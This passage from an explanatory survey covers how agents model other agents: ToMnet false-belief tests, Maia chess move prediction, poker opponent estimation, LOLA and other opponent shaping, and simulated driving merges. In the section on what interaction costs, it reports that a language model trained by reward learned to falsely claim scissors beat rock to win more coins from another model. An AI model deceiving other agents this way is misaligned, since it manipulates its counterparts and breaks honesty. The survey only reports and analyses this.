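Learned predictors have a clearer advantage with agents that don't plan well. In their third experiment, Rabinowitz and colleagues used agents that were themselves neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. Some were blind but had a memory, some saw a 5 × 5 patch around them but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The researchers trained the ToMnet on 120 of these agents and tested it on 120 new ones. A version with only the prediction net typically gave the true next action a probability of about 33%. Adding the character net raised this to 42%, and adding the mental state net as well raised it to 48%. The network also separated the agents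 without memory into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following walls on the left and one that followed walls on the right. A predictor that assumed the agents planned sensibly towards a goal would not have captured this habit.

### The false-belief test

To test whether children understand false beliefs, psychologists tell them a story in which Sally leaves an object somewhere and goes away, and someone else moves it. The child has to say where Sally will look. Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of this test for their mazes. An agent sees the blue object it prefers but must first walk to a star. When it gets there, the objects may swap places. An agent that sees the swap is much less likely to turn back towards the old spot. An agent too far away to see the swap still turns back, as it would if the objects had not moved.

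The ToMnet received the whole maze as input, including every swap, so it had to distinguish the maze's actual state from what the agent could have seen. It predicted the right pattern, although it slightly overestimated the influence of distant swaps. The pattern held even when training included no swaps. When the population included agents with different fields of view, the ToMnet inferred from past behaviour roughly how far each could see.

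Rabinowitz and colleagues attribute this to watching competent agents with limited sight, not to anything special in the network's design. A network could pass the next-move test by representing beliefs, or just by learning that changes far from an agent don't affect what it does next. The researchers also trained a version to state each agent's beliefs, but this required the agents' own reports of where they thought the objects were. They doubt that this approach will scale, because real agents seldom provide such reports.

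Later networks have gone further in some respects. *Spontaneous High-Order Generalization in Neural Theory-of-Mind Networks* (2025) describes a network that was trained only on questions about what one agent believes, then tested on questions about beliefs about beliefs. With three possible answers, its average accuracy ranged from 56% to 79% across settings, against 33% for guessing. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses a similar network in Overcooked, a game in which partners share a kitchen. The network predicts what the partner intends to do, such as pick up an onion. Researchers must list the possible intentions in advance, so this design relies more on hand-made lists than the ToMnet did.

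### Predicting human moves in chess

Two strong chess engines failed to predict most human moves, even though chess should suit planners. Both players want to win, so there is no goal to infer, and engines search for the best move far better than any person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) tested how often the engines chose the move a human played. Stockfish, a classical search engine, matched 33–41% of moves, and Leela, which learned by playing itself, matched at most 46%.

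Limiting how far ahead Stockfish could look made it weaker but didn't make it play like a weak human. Its strongest versions best predicted the moves of players at almost every level. Nine networks called Maia, each trained on 12 million games from one band of player ratings, matched 46–52% of players' moves, and each did best on players near its own band. They also predicted large mistakes better than Leela did. Adding a short search to Maia cut its accuracy by 5–10 percentage points.

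Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Maia-2*, replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings as inputs. They compared it with the earlier systems on the same human moves:

| Percentage of human moves matched | Skilled players | Advanced players | Masters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish (depth 15) | 36.9 | 39.8 | 44.6 | 40.4 |
| Leela (best version tested) | 40.5 | 44.5 | 48.7 | 44.5 |
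| Maia (trained on players rated about 1500) | 50.8 | 52.6 | 50.8 | 51.4 |
| Maia-2 | 51.7 | 54.2 | 53.9 | 53.3 |

The engines predict stronger human players more accurately, as one would expect if they predict good play. Neither engine had settings fitted to human games, so the table is evidence against assuming near-perfect play, but not against every planner.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents the latest version, Maia-3, which was trained on fast online games. It matched 57.1% of moves across 884,049 positions, against 52.0% for Maia-2. The previous record was 55.9%, held by Allie, the system in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). Allie reached 55.7% without search, so search doesn't always harm prediction, but it added very little. Maia-3 also predicted much better when it was given the previous seven positions. The best move rarely depends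 on how a position arose, but the moves people choose evidently do, so a network trained on their games can use the earlier positions to predict them.

Maia-2 predicts beginners' chess moves without playing as a beginner would. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) examined positions where it predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones. Simple classifiers could detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, from the network's internal activity with about 96% accuracy at every rating. Retraining only the output layer raised the share of best moves at the lowest ratings from 14% to 83%. The network still represented the position accurately at low ratings, but the rating changed how that information affected the predicted move. A predictor can therefore get a novice's mistake right without containing a model of what the novice fails to see.

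Predicting one particular player takes more data. According to *Matilda* (2026), retraining Maia on an individual's games improves accuracy by 4–5 points, but this requires at least 5,000 games. A later system, Maia4All, starts from players who resemble the new player and needs only about 20 games. As with the ToMnet, experience of many agents reduces how much the observer has to learn about a new one.

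### Opponents who hide their cards

Chess records show everything a player could see, but in poker, a player who folds never reveals their card, so an observer doesn't know what situation that player was responding to. Nguyen, Seo and Wang published two ways to handle this in *Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (November 2026).

The first, SLME, starts with a library of known strategies and estimates how often the opponent uses each. Suppose the library contains a bluffer and a cautious player, and a certain hand had probability 0.06 against the bluffer and 0.02 against the cautious player. If both strategies start with equal weight, the bluffer gets 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02) = 75% of the credit for that hand. SLME averages each strategy's credit over all hands, uses the averages as new weights, and repeats until the weights settle. An older Bayesian method assumes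 that the opponent follows one library strategy throughout, so it can assign nearly all the probability to one strategy even when the opponent switches between several.

The second method, OISR, needs no library. It estimates the probability of each action at every decision point that could have come up in the recorded hands:

P(action) = (expected times chosen + λ) / (expected visits + total λ)

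This has the same form as the Dirichlet formula, with λ as the imaginary sightings. The counts are *expected* counts because the opponent's cards are hidden. If the opponent might have held either of two cards, the method divides the sighting between the two cases according to its current estimate, then recalculates the estimate.

Nguyen and colleagues tested both methods in Leduc poker, a miniature game with 468 decision points per player, and in a negotiation game. They measured how much a player loses by replying to the estimated strategy instead of the true one. On their scale, 0 is a perfect reply and 1 is as bad as assuming the opponent acts at random. When a mixture of library strategies could reproduce the opponent's strategy, SLME's loss fell below 0.01 with as many recorded games as the opponent had decision points. The methods without a library didn't reach that level even with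 a hundred times as many games.

When no mixture could reproduce the opponent, SLME did no better than assuming random play, however much data it had. OISR reached 0.02–0.06, but needed a hundred games per decision point, or 46,800 hands of Leduc. This was a severe test, because these opponents had random habits at every decision point, and nothing learned at one point helped at another. A human player would probably be more consistent.

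Nguyen and colleagues also proved that OISR's predictions of everything the observer can see become correct in the long run. Some strategies will always look the same to the observer, but it doesn't need to tell them apart because they have the same best reply. The proof assumes that the opponent's strategy stays fixed and that the observer keeps trying all its options. When the observer explored by acting at random in a tenth of its decisions, its average loss against the unfamiliar opponents rose from 0.49 to 1.4 over 4,680 hands.

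### Agents outside the training data

SLME's failure illustrates the main objection to learned predictors: they can be badly wrong about agents unlike those in their records, and nothing in the method guarantees a warning. In the Dirichlet example, an observer that has only met agents with strong favourites sees a new agent go up once and predicts "up" at 73%. If the agent comes from the more even population, the right forecast is 25%. Rabinowitz and colleagues found that the ToMnet predicted worse when they tested it on a population other than the one it had trained on.

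The usual reply is to train on a broader population. Suppose half the agents come from each of the two populations. After one "up", both kinds are still equally likely, so the forecast is the average of 0.73 and 0.25, or 0.49. A second "up" is about three times as probable from an agent with a strong favourite, so it raises the probability that the agent is of that kind to 0.75 and the forecast to 0.70. The ToMnet learned to make this sort of inference when it trained on a mixture. This training makes an observer more cautious about agents from the first population, since an observer trained only on that population would already forecast 0.84. The mixture also doesn't cover every kind of agent. If an agent strictly alternates between up and down, an observer that only counts actions will keep predicting about 50% for each.

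Experiments in Overcooked that train an agent with many partners and then pair it with new ones give mixed evidence on whether varied partners help. In *PopGen* (2026), a more diverse set of training partners raised both the average reward and the reward with the worst new partner, though the average levelled off beyond four partners. A study in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found almost no such link. Across its training populations, two measures of diversity had a rank correlation of −0.4 with performance, and a third had 0.3. The correlation was much stronger, at 0.7, for a measure of whether the agent responded to what its partner was doing. The agent trained with the most varied behaviour scored very low on that measure, and may have learned one routine that worked tolerably with every partner. This evidence is indirect, because the agents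 learned to act and not to predict, but it suggests that variety helps only if training also rewards telling partners apart.

Broader training data also can't make up for a missing input. Maia-3 learned from games with moderately fast time limits, excluding positions that arose after either player had dropped below 30 seconds. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two networks on the same 1.8 billion positions, which included much faster games and time trouble, but gave only one of them clock information. When players had less than 5% of their time left, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The network with clock information predicted 11.4%, and the one without it predicted 9.5%. When Dziwniel and Lu changed the clock input to show plenty of time left, the first network's predicted blunder rate for the same positions fell to 9.0%.

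## The case for learning through interaction

A robot that can predict its colleague's next move still has to work out how to respond. With model-free learning, it can skip the prediction and learn good responses directly from reward. This also avoids errors in modeling the colleague. A planner may assume the colleague acts more rationally than it does, and a fitted predictor may have been trained on data from the wrong robots, but interaction exposes the robot to the colleague's actual responses. Interaction also shows how the colleague treats this particular robot, which logs may not. If the colleague gives way only to robots that don't slow down, a log of its encounters with cautious robots won't show this.

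Learning from reward can produce behaviour that seems to need a model of another agent's mind. In *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020) simulated an experiment in which a subordinate chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one could not see all of it. The simulated subordinate received +1000 for eating food the dominant could not see, −1000 for eating food the dominant could see, and −0.1 for every step. To choose well, it had to combine the dominant's position and orientation with the food's position. It learned to pass simple tests of this kind from the rewards alone.

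The ToMnet also learned how sight affects behaviour, but it only watched, and it could see the whole maze. The subordinate had to act while seeing only part of its world. Its network presumably tracks the dominant's line of sight in some way, so "model-free" here means only that the agent had no separately built or trained predictor. The task was easier than most in one respect, because the dominant never learned.

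### When the co-player learns too

In *independent learning*, every agent learns from its own reward and ignores the fact that the others are learning too. Researchers call such an agent a *naive learner*. The standard example of what can go wrong is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time, round after round, whether to cooperate or defect. A player's reward in each round is:

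| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 2 | 0 |

A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Suppose that the co-player starts by cooperating half the time, whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns the agent 0 on average and defecting earns it 1, so it learns to defect. The co-player learns to defect in the same way. Once both defect, defecting earns 0 and cooperating earns −1. Each agent's estimates were correct when it made them, but they became wrong as its partner learned. Both would earn 1 if they both cooperated, but neither gains by switching alone.

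The repeated game does allow better outcomes. A player using *tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the other's last move, and two such players earn 1 each in every round. Naive learners rarely get there. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, ran 50 pairs of them, which ended with an average of 0.02 points per round. (Their payoffs were all 2 points lower than those in the table, which leaves the incentives the same, so the figures given here add the 2 back.)

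Language models start out more cooperative, but independent learning has the same effect on them. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) trained pairs of small language models with independent learning, and the pairs settled on mutual defection. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that models from several families played greedily in three games. In one game, each player gets a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and coins are worth ten times as much to the player with the better hand. The players exchange messages and then propose how many coins to take. After training, the models told each other the truth about their hands but still asked for all the coins.

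Learning can also destroy cooperation that already exists. In *The Price of Paranoia* (2026), Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues analysed games in which both players do best by cooperating, but only if each can rely on the other. Once the noise that each player's learning creates for the other passes a threshold, cooperation collapses and does not recover.

### Anticipating the co-player's learning

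Foerster and colleagues proposed that an agent should take the other's learning into account. Their method is known as LOLA, after the paper's title. A naive learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its expected reward against the co-player's current policy θ₂. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × ∂V₂/∂θ₂

Here Δθ₂ is the learning step that the agent expects the co-player to take next, and η is the size of that step. The step depends on θ₁ because the co-player learns from how the agent treats it. The agent differentiates through the step, which means it calculates how a small change in its own policy would alter the co-player's step. It then favours changes that lead the co-player to learn something useful to the agent.

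A simplified version of the prisoner's dilemma shows why this matters. Suppose that agent 1 cooperates with probability b after the other has defected and b + x after it has cooperated, so that x measures how strongly it repays cooperation. Agent 2 just cooperates with probability y. Their average rewards per round are

V₁ = 2y − (b + xy)

V₂ = 2(b + xy) − y

For each unit of y, agent 2 gains 2x − 1, so it learns to cooperate only if x is above 0.5. But if agent 1 is a naive learner, it takes y as given and notices only that each unit of x costs it y points, so it learns to repay less. A LOLA agent also counts the effect on agent 2's next step. Each unit of x makes that step larger by 2η, and each unit of y is worth 2 − x to agent 1. The slope that it follows is therefore

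−y + 2η(2 − x)

With y = 0.5, x = 0.2 and η = 0.25, this is −0.5 + 0.9 = 0.4. The naive learner reduces x, while the LOLA agent increases it and so moves towards tit-for-tat.

In the full game, pairs of LOLA agents averaged 0.94 points per round. When Foerster and colleagues paired a LOLA agent with a naive learner, the LOLA agent earned 0.72 and the naive learner 0.46. Even the naive learner did far better than it would have against another naive learner.

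LOLA depends heavily on its model of the other agent, which must include the co-player's network weights, rewards and learning rule. Foerster and colleagues also tried replacing the true weights with a copy fitted to the co-player's behaviour, much as in behaviour cloning. In their coin game, which differs from the one in the Self Other-Modeling experiments, each player earns a point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose 2 points. About 80% of the coins that agents picked up were their own colour when they used the true weights, compared with about 60% when they used the fitted copy.

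A LOLA agent also assumes that its co-player is naive, which is false when both use LOLA. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) explains that each agent then pushes ahead because it expects the other to adjust, and together they can overshoot outcomes where ordinary learners would have settled. An obvious fix is a second-order LOLA agent that assumes its co-player uses LOLA, then a third-order agent, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues showed in *COLA* (2022) that this series need not converge. In one simple game with small learning steps, the mismatch between what the agents assumed and what they did shrank from 0.08 at the first order to 0.000002 at the sixth. With steps ten times as large, it grew from 128 to 131,072.

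Willi and colleagues avoided the series by training two update rules so that, from the start, each correctly predicted the other's updates. These rules worked with a wider range of step sizes. But Willi and colleagues also proved that even mutually correct rules can move away from the stable outcomes, so the false assumption was not the whole problem.

Later methods let the agent experience the co-player's learning instead of calculating through the co-player's update. Garcia Segura and colleagues, for example, had a language model, the "shaper", play five 20-round games in a row against a naive learner. The naive learner updates its weights after every game, but the shaper updates only after all five, and its prompt includes a running count of the outcomes. The shaper's reward covers the whole series, so it can learn that a move that loses points in game one may teach the co-player something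 that earns the shaper points in game four. The shapers learned to steer their co-players into outcomes the shapers could exploit, or into coordination where the game rewarded it.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of long horizon to explain why such agents sometimes cooperate. Against naive learners, they learn *extortion*. Suppose an agent cooperates 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates and never after its co-player defects. A co-player that always cooperates then earns 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2 per round, more than the 0 it would get by defecting. The extorter earns 2 − 0.6 = 1.4. When two extorters meet, each makes cooperation worthwhile for the other, so both learn to cooperate more.

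Agents need experience with both naive learners and other far-sighted agents. Meulemans and colleagues found that a group made up only of far-sighted agents could not escape mutual defection, because no agent could watch another learn. When naive learners were added to the group, the far-sighted agents came to cooperate with one another. The same analysis explains LOLA's success. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the real co-player's policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner still behaves much like the real extorter it is facing. When Meulemans and colleagues had the agents look many steps ahead, this resemblance disappeared, and both agents kept trying to extort each other.

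Other successors reduce what the agent has to know about its co-player. Piche and colleagues adapted a method called Advantage Alignment, which makes an agent more likely to help its co-player if the agent has been doing well recently, and more likely to hurt it if not. Training requires information about the co-player's rewards, but the trained agent does not need it. In the coin-splitting game, pairs trained this way averaged 41.6 points per round, compared with 27.5 for naive learners and a maximum of about 50. However, two of the eight training runs still ended in greedy play.

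Lee, Wang and colleagues went further in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (November 2026) and trained a network to serve as the learning rule. Once trained, the network uses only the agent's own experience and payoffs. It had the highest average score in a tournament against earlier methods, some of which could read their opponents' policies. However, one of its inputs is an estimate of how often the opponent chose each action in each situation, which is a small agent model similar to the counts in fictitious play.

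### Cooperation without a model of learning

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, February 2026) showed that agents can learn to cooperate without any built-in assumption about how others learn. The agents played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each was a small recurrent network with a memory that carried over between rounds, so it could base its choices on the whole game so far.

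A learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. The fixed strategy consisted of five random probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of opponent it had. Weis and colleagues tried two learning methods, a standard model-free one called A2C and a new one that uses a learned model. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other.

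They then tested two changes to the set-up. In one, they gave each agent the five numbers when it met a fixed strategy and a distinct marker when it met another learner. In the other, they removed the fixed strategies. The agents ended in mutual defection both times. The first result is surprising because accurate information about the opponent left every agent worse off.

To find out why, Weis and colleagues rebuilt the process in stages:

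1. They trained an agent against the random fixed strategies only. It learned to work out its opponent's strategy during a game and switch to the best reply. Its weights stay the same during a game, so this adaptation takes place in the network's memory. This is *in-context learning*.
2. They froze that agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, because the frozen agent's habit of adapting made it possible to push it into cooperating on unfair terms.
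3. They let two of these extorters play and learn from each other. Each drew more cooperation out of the other within a game, and the weight updates between games then reinforced it.

In the mixed pool, all of this happens together. The fixed strategies keep every agent adaptable, adaptable agents are worth extorting, and mutual extortion turns into cooperation. Each agent learns quickly within a game and slowly across games, so the pool doesn't need separate naive and far-sighted agents. The labels prevent the first step, because an agent that already knows its opponent has no reason to adapt during the game. Other agents then have nothing to gain by trying to shape it.

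The stages make this explanation fairly convincing for the game tested, but that game has only two players and two actions. The third stage was also less reliable with A2C. The A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

Weis and colleagues suggest that the same process could work in large language models, which already adapt in context and have trained on varied behaviour. The kind of variety may matter, though. When Piche and colleagues trained language models against stored earlier versions of the same models, without the Advantage Alignment term, every run ended in greedy play. Earlier versions of a model that is becoming greedy may not differ enough to reward adaptation, whereas random strategies include many that repay cooperation and many that don't.

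### Simulation inside a model learned from experience

The new method in these experiments, Predictive Policy Improvement, combines all three approaches to agent modelling. It uses a *sequence model*, a network that predicts the next item in the record of a game, whether that is an observation, a reward or the agent's own action. Since each observation includes the co-player's last move, the network is also a learned predictor of the co-player. The agent chooses its actions with the rule

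π(a | h) ∝ p(a | h) × exp(β × Q(h, a))

Here h is the game so far, and the prior p(a | h) is the probability that the sequence model gives to the agent itself taking action a. The agent estimates Q, the value of that action, by averaging 15-round rollouts in which the sequence model predicts both players' moves and the rewards.

β controls how far the estimates can move the agent from its usual behaviour, and Weis and colleagues set it to 0.01. Suppose the model gives cooperating and defecting equal probability, and the rollouts estimate 10 points for cooperating and 2 for defecting. The odds of cooperating become e^(0.01 × 8), or about 1.08 to 1, so its probability rises from 50% to 52%. Small steps are sensible because the rollouts rely on both players continuing to behave roughly as the model predicts, and a large change in the agent's behaviour could make those predictions wrong.

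The method first trains its model of player behaviour on 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. It then runs 30 phases. In each phase, the agent plays 20,000 games using the rule, and a freshly initialised network trains on all the games collected so far. Because those games include the improved play, the new network's prior already contains some of the improvement, and the next phase builds on it.

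The agent therefore gets its data from interaction, fits a predictor to the data, and runs its simulations inside that predictor. The data limit how accurate the simulations can be. The agent's predictions also affect the games it will later learn from, which makes it harder to say when two such agents have modelled each other correctly. A2C reached cooperation in the mixed pool without simulated rollouts, so the rollouts were not essential to cooperation there.

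### What interaction costs

The 30 phases total 600,000 games, or 60 million rounds, of a game with only two actions. A warehouse robot playing one 100-round game a minute, day and night, would need more than a year to finish them. A model-free learner may also fail to learn something important in the time it has. In the Self Other-Modeling experiments, the agent without a model of its partner kept collecting the harmful coins.

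Some of those games go badly, and mistakes with real partners have real consequences. The simulated chimpanzee learned about the dominant's line of sight through harmless penalties of 1,000 points, but a robot that learns right of way from collisions can cause damage or injury. The partner may also be worse off while an agent learns. In the mixed pool, the learning agents went through a period of trying to extort each other before they cooperated. Piche and colleagues trained one language model against a fixed copy of a larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in the coin-splitting game. The trained model sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get more coins, and the larger model accepted this. The trained model learned this response from reward alone, and nothing in its training discouraged the lie.

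An agent also learns nothing through interaction about actions it never tries. Suppose an agent that always defects meets a tit-for-tat player. After the first round, it sees only defection, as it would against a player that always defects. If it cooperated once, it would lose 1 point in that round, and the other player would cooperate in the next, giving it 2. Until it cooperates, its experience gives it no reason to expect that gain. A driver who never tries to merge in front of anyone has the same problem. A planner or a predictor trained on other agents could indicate that the attempt is worth making.

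## How much data each approach needs and how well it extrapolates

In *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (human–robot interaction), Swamy, Schulz and colleagues (2019) built a simulation around the problem of the driver who never tries to merge. They tested a planner-based learner, a learned predictor and a model-free learner on the same merging task, and measured how each one's performance changed with the amount of data.

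### A merge in simulated traffic

A robot car starts in the middle of three lanes. Two trucks ahead block the middle and right lanes, and a simulated human driver is approaching from behind. The robot can let the driver pass and then move left, or it can merge in front and count on the driver to slow down. Merging in front earns a higher reward because the robot loses less time.

The simulated driver plans five steps ahead and chooses the plan with the lowest penalty, which is a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the robot, closeness to the lane edges, slow progress, harsh steering or acceleration, and leaving the road. The simulation also gives the driver the robot's plan, which prevents an endless chain of each predicting the other.

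The planner-based learner models the driver as minimising a cost function of this kind and estimates the five weights by inverse reinforcement learning. The learned predictor, which Swamy and colleagues call a "black box", is a neural network with three layers of 128 units. It predicts the driver's actions from both cars' recent movements, their current positions and the robot's plan. With either model, the robot then searches for the plan that earns the most reward if the prediction is right. The model-free learner, a standard algorithm called PPO, adjusts the robot's policy directly from reward.

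Swamy and colleagues trained the black box on three kinds of data:

1. *Off-policy* data show the driver near a car that holds a constant speed. The planner-based learner used only these recordings.
2. *On-policy* data come from the robot's own driving. The robot plans with its current predictor, records how the driver responds, retrains the predictor and repeats.
3. *Idealised* data also include recordings of a robot that already drives in the best possible way. A real robot couldn't obtain these, but recordings of people merging in front of one another might be a fair substitute.

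On-policy data matter because a predictor's errors can build up. If a network is wrong 1% of the time in situations like those in its training data, and mistakes don't affect later predictions, a 50-step rollout will contain 0.5 mistakes on average. But a mistake can take the imagined cars into unfamiliar situations where every later prediction is wrong. The number of mistakes can then grow in proportion to εT², where ε is the error rate and T is the number of steps. Here that is 0.01 × 50², or 25. Collecting data while using the predictor adds those unfamiliar situations to its training data.

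The planner-based learner did best, and it was ahead even before it was trained on any interaction. Swamy and colleagues had first trained both it and the black box on recordings of the driver alone on the road, so the two began with very similar predictions. But the robot's search also depends on how those predictions change when the robot changes its plan. The black box's predictions barely changed, because the recordings contained no reactions to other cars. The planner-based learner included a penalty for getting close to other cars, so it could predict that the driver would slow down if the robot pulled in.

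With idealised data, the black box eventually matched the planner-based learner but needed about ten times as much data. With off-policy or on-policy data, the black box didn't improve. PPO needed several orders of magnitude more data than either learner and still earned far less reward.

The PPO result is weak evidence against model-free learning in general. PPO was not the most data-efficient method available, and its random exploration is poorly suited to a manoeuvre that needs precise steering. The other learners could also plan ahead using the cars' equations of motion, which PPO lacked.

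The planner-based learner also had help, because it started with the same five features and planning method as the driver and only had to find the weights. Swamy and colleagues say it would have failed in the same way as the black box if its initial training had given the closeness feature no weight and the off-policy data had shown no influence between the cars.

### The exploration trap

The on-policy black box kept collecting data from the task it was meant to learn, yet it never improved. Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Say that merging in front earns 10 points if the driver slows down and costs 100 if not, while waiting earns 4. If p is the predicted probability that the driver slows down, merging is better when

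10p − 100(1 − p) > 4

which means p must be above about 0.95. A robot that starts with p = 0.1 waits. It then records a driver passing a robot that waited, which would happen whether the true probability was 0.1 or 0.99. A thousand more such recordings leave p where it was, so the robot goes on waiting.

A small test would get the robot out of this trap. Perhaps it can lose 1 point by edging towards the lane to see whether the driver makes room. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 10% chance that drivers on this road always make room, and a successful merge earns 6 points more than waiting. The expected gain from the test on the current merge is then only 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 points, which is less than the 1 point lost, so a robot that considers only the current merge will never run the test. But if the robot expects to make 100 merges on this road, the expected gain is 60 points.

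Testing how other drivers respond can also help within a single merge, if the robot can still change its plan after seeing the response. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, built a planner that does this with a learned predictor. It generates many candidate plans for the robot and, for each one, samples several ways the surrounding cars might respond. It then calculates each plan's expected cost and combines the plans with weights proportional to exp(−cost / β), where β controls how strongly the planner favours low-cost plans. The planner gets no explicit bonus for gathering information, but edging forward scores well when the uncertainty it removes would have added more to the expected cost than edging forward does.

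In simulated traffic, this planner drove more safely and efficiently than planners that ignore the robot's influence on other cars and planners that account for it but don't probe. A learned predictor can therefore represent a robot's influence on other drivers, which the earlier black box failed to do without idealised data. Both networks received the robot's plan as an input, so that input alone doesn't explain the difference. The training data is a likelier explanation, because the newer predictor is a smaller version of SMART, a type of model that learns from large collections of real traffic, where cars often make room for one another. Swamy and colleagues had suggested adding recordings of people interacting for the same reason. But Mustafa and colleagues didn't vary the training data to test this, or measure whether a planner-based model would have needed less data.

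*Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026) also has a robot probe other drivers, in merges and at a four-way intersection without signals. Its simulated drivers react predictably to each probe, so a single reaction is unusually informative. A real driver might brake for another reason or not notice the robot.

### Drivers who break the planner's assumptions

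No planner describes people perfectly, so Swamy and colleagues also changed the simulated driver in eight ways. Some changes affected how the driver planned. One driver had blind spots, one looked only one step ahead, and one swerved out of its lane whenever the robot turned slightly towards it. Other changes affected what the driver wanted or could do. One driver disliked having cars in its blind spot, one minded cars ahead or behind more than cars alongside, and one could turn and accelerate only half as hard. A panicky driver had the same weaker controls and stopped abruptly when another car came within two car lengths behind it. An aggressive driver tried to stay in front of the robot.

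The planner-based learner still performed better at first with every driver. The black box, which had idealised data where possible, caught up in most cases but never overtook it. The planner-based learner's advantage did not come from better predictions. With the aggressive driver, the robot received more reward because this learner wrongly predicted that the driver would slow down.

The robot planned only a few steps ahead, and its wrong prediction happened to offset this. Suppose, for example, that a robot that merges in front of the aggressive driver loses 8 points over the next five steps and then gains 1 point per step for 20 steps. If it predicts the driver accurately but plans only five steps ahead, it calculates a loss of 8 and doesn't merge. If it wrongly predicts that the driver will yield, it may expect to gain 2 points in those five steps, so it merges and ends up 12 points ahead.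 It would also merge if it predicted accurately and planned 25 steps ahead.

This makes the planner-based learner look more robust to wrong assumptions than it may be. In another task, the same kind of error, combined with a short horizon, could cause a crash. Swamy and colleagues expect that a black box with enough suitable data would usually outperform a planner with wrong assumptions, although it didn't here.

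When models trained on the original driver were used with the altered drivers without retraining, the planner-based model generally transferred better. Drivers that looked only one step ahead, had weaker controls or panicked also drove more slowly. This made merging in front of them even more advantageous, and the planner-based model still predicted that it would work. The black-box model predicted poorly because these drivers produced situations unlike those in its training data.

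The choice of task affects all these results. In an earlier version, the robot approached a driver from behind and tried to get the driver to move out of the way. Most wrong predictions still had the driver leaving the lane, so they led to the right plan, and random predictions would have been about as useful as accurate ones. Swamy and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which the robot had to predict how it would influence the driver. The planner's lead is therefore evidence only about tasks of that kind with simulated drivers.

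A planner's predictions can depend heavily on the payoffs it is given. Song (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Competitive Human Driving*, used recordings of drivers on German highways to predict cut-ins, in which a driver changes lanes into a tight gap and forces the car behind to react. Song compared models that treat the two drivers as players in a game who usually, but not always, choose the better action. An established model took its payoffs from physics-based formulas, while Song's models learned them from the recordings. Only 4.4% of the cut-ins that the established model predicted took place, compared with up to 51.0% for the learned models.

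The comparison is somewhat unfair to the established model because its designers built it for all kinds of lane changes. It also doesn't show whether a black-box model would have done better, because every model in it assumes that drivers weigh payoffs. But it suggests that Swamy and colleagues' planner needed so little data partly because they had already given it the right features.

### Writing programs that explain behaviour

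A predictor doesn't have to be a planner or a neural network. A robot that patrols a wall may just be following a short routine, such as "go right until you hit a wall, then go down". Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, developed a method called ROTE that searches for routines like this. The name stands for Representing Others' Trajectories as Executables, meaning that it turns observed behaviour into programs that a computer can run. It works as follows:

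1. The system records what the other agent did in each situation, typically for 20 steps. A language model can first summarise the record in words, though this is optional.
2. The language model writes 30 short Python programs, each of which could have produced that behaviour. It also supplies each program's prior probability, which is the probability it gave to writing that exact text.
3. The system runs each program on the recorded situations. If the program chooses the action that the agent took, that action gets a probability of 1 − ε. If not, it gets ε / (number of actions − 1), which allows for occasional deviations from the routine.
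4. It multiplies these probabilities together and then by the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. Programs that explain almost nothing may be replaced by new ones.
5. To predict the next action, it runs the programs on the current situation and takes a weighted vote.

With six possible actions and ε = 0.1, a correct prediction contributes a factor of 0.9 and a wrong one a factor of 0.02. If one program matches 18 of the 20 observed actions and another matches 15, the three extra matches favour the first by (0.9 / 0.02)³, or about 91,000 to 1. Even if the language model had assigned the second program 1,000 times the prior probability of the first, the first would end up about 91 times as likely. Twenty steps are therefore enough to choose between candidate programs, but they don't help if the language model never writes a suitable one. Type-based methods have the same problem when the true type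 is missing from their list.

Jha and colleagues compared ROTE with behaviour cloning, AutoToM and direct prompting. AutoToM automates inverse planning by using a language model to propose the agent's possible goals and beliefs. In direct prompting, a language model is given the record and predicts the next action.

Most of the tests used Construction, a 10 × 10 grid with walls and coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs to control the agents, ranging from simple patrols to searches for the shortest route to a block of a certain colour. In other tests, ten people acted out the same ten routines from descriptions, without seeing the code. A third set of tests used Partnr, a simulated household in which agents run by language models do chores. The task was to predict which of 19 tools, such as "pick" or "place", an agent would use next.

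The table gives the best accuracy of each method that used a language model. The Construction figures are for predicting several steps ahead, and the Partnr figures are for one step. The last row shows what uniform random guessing would score.

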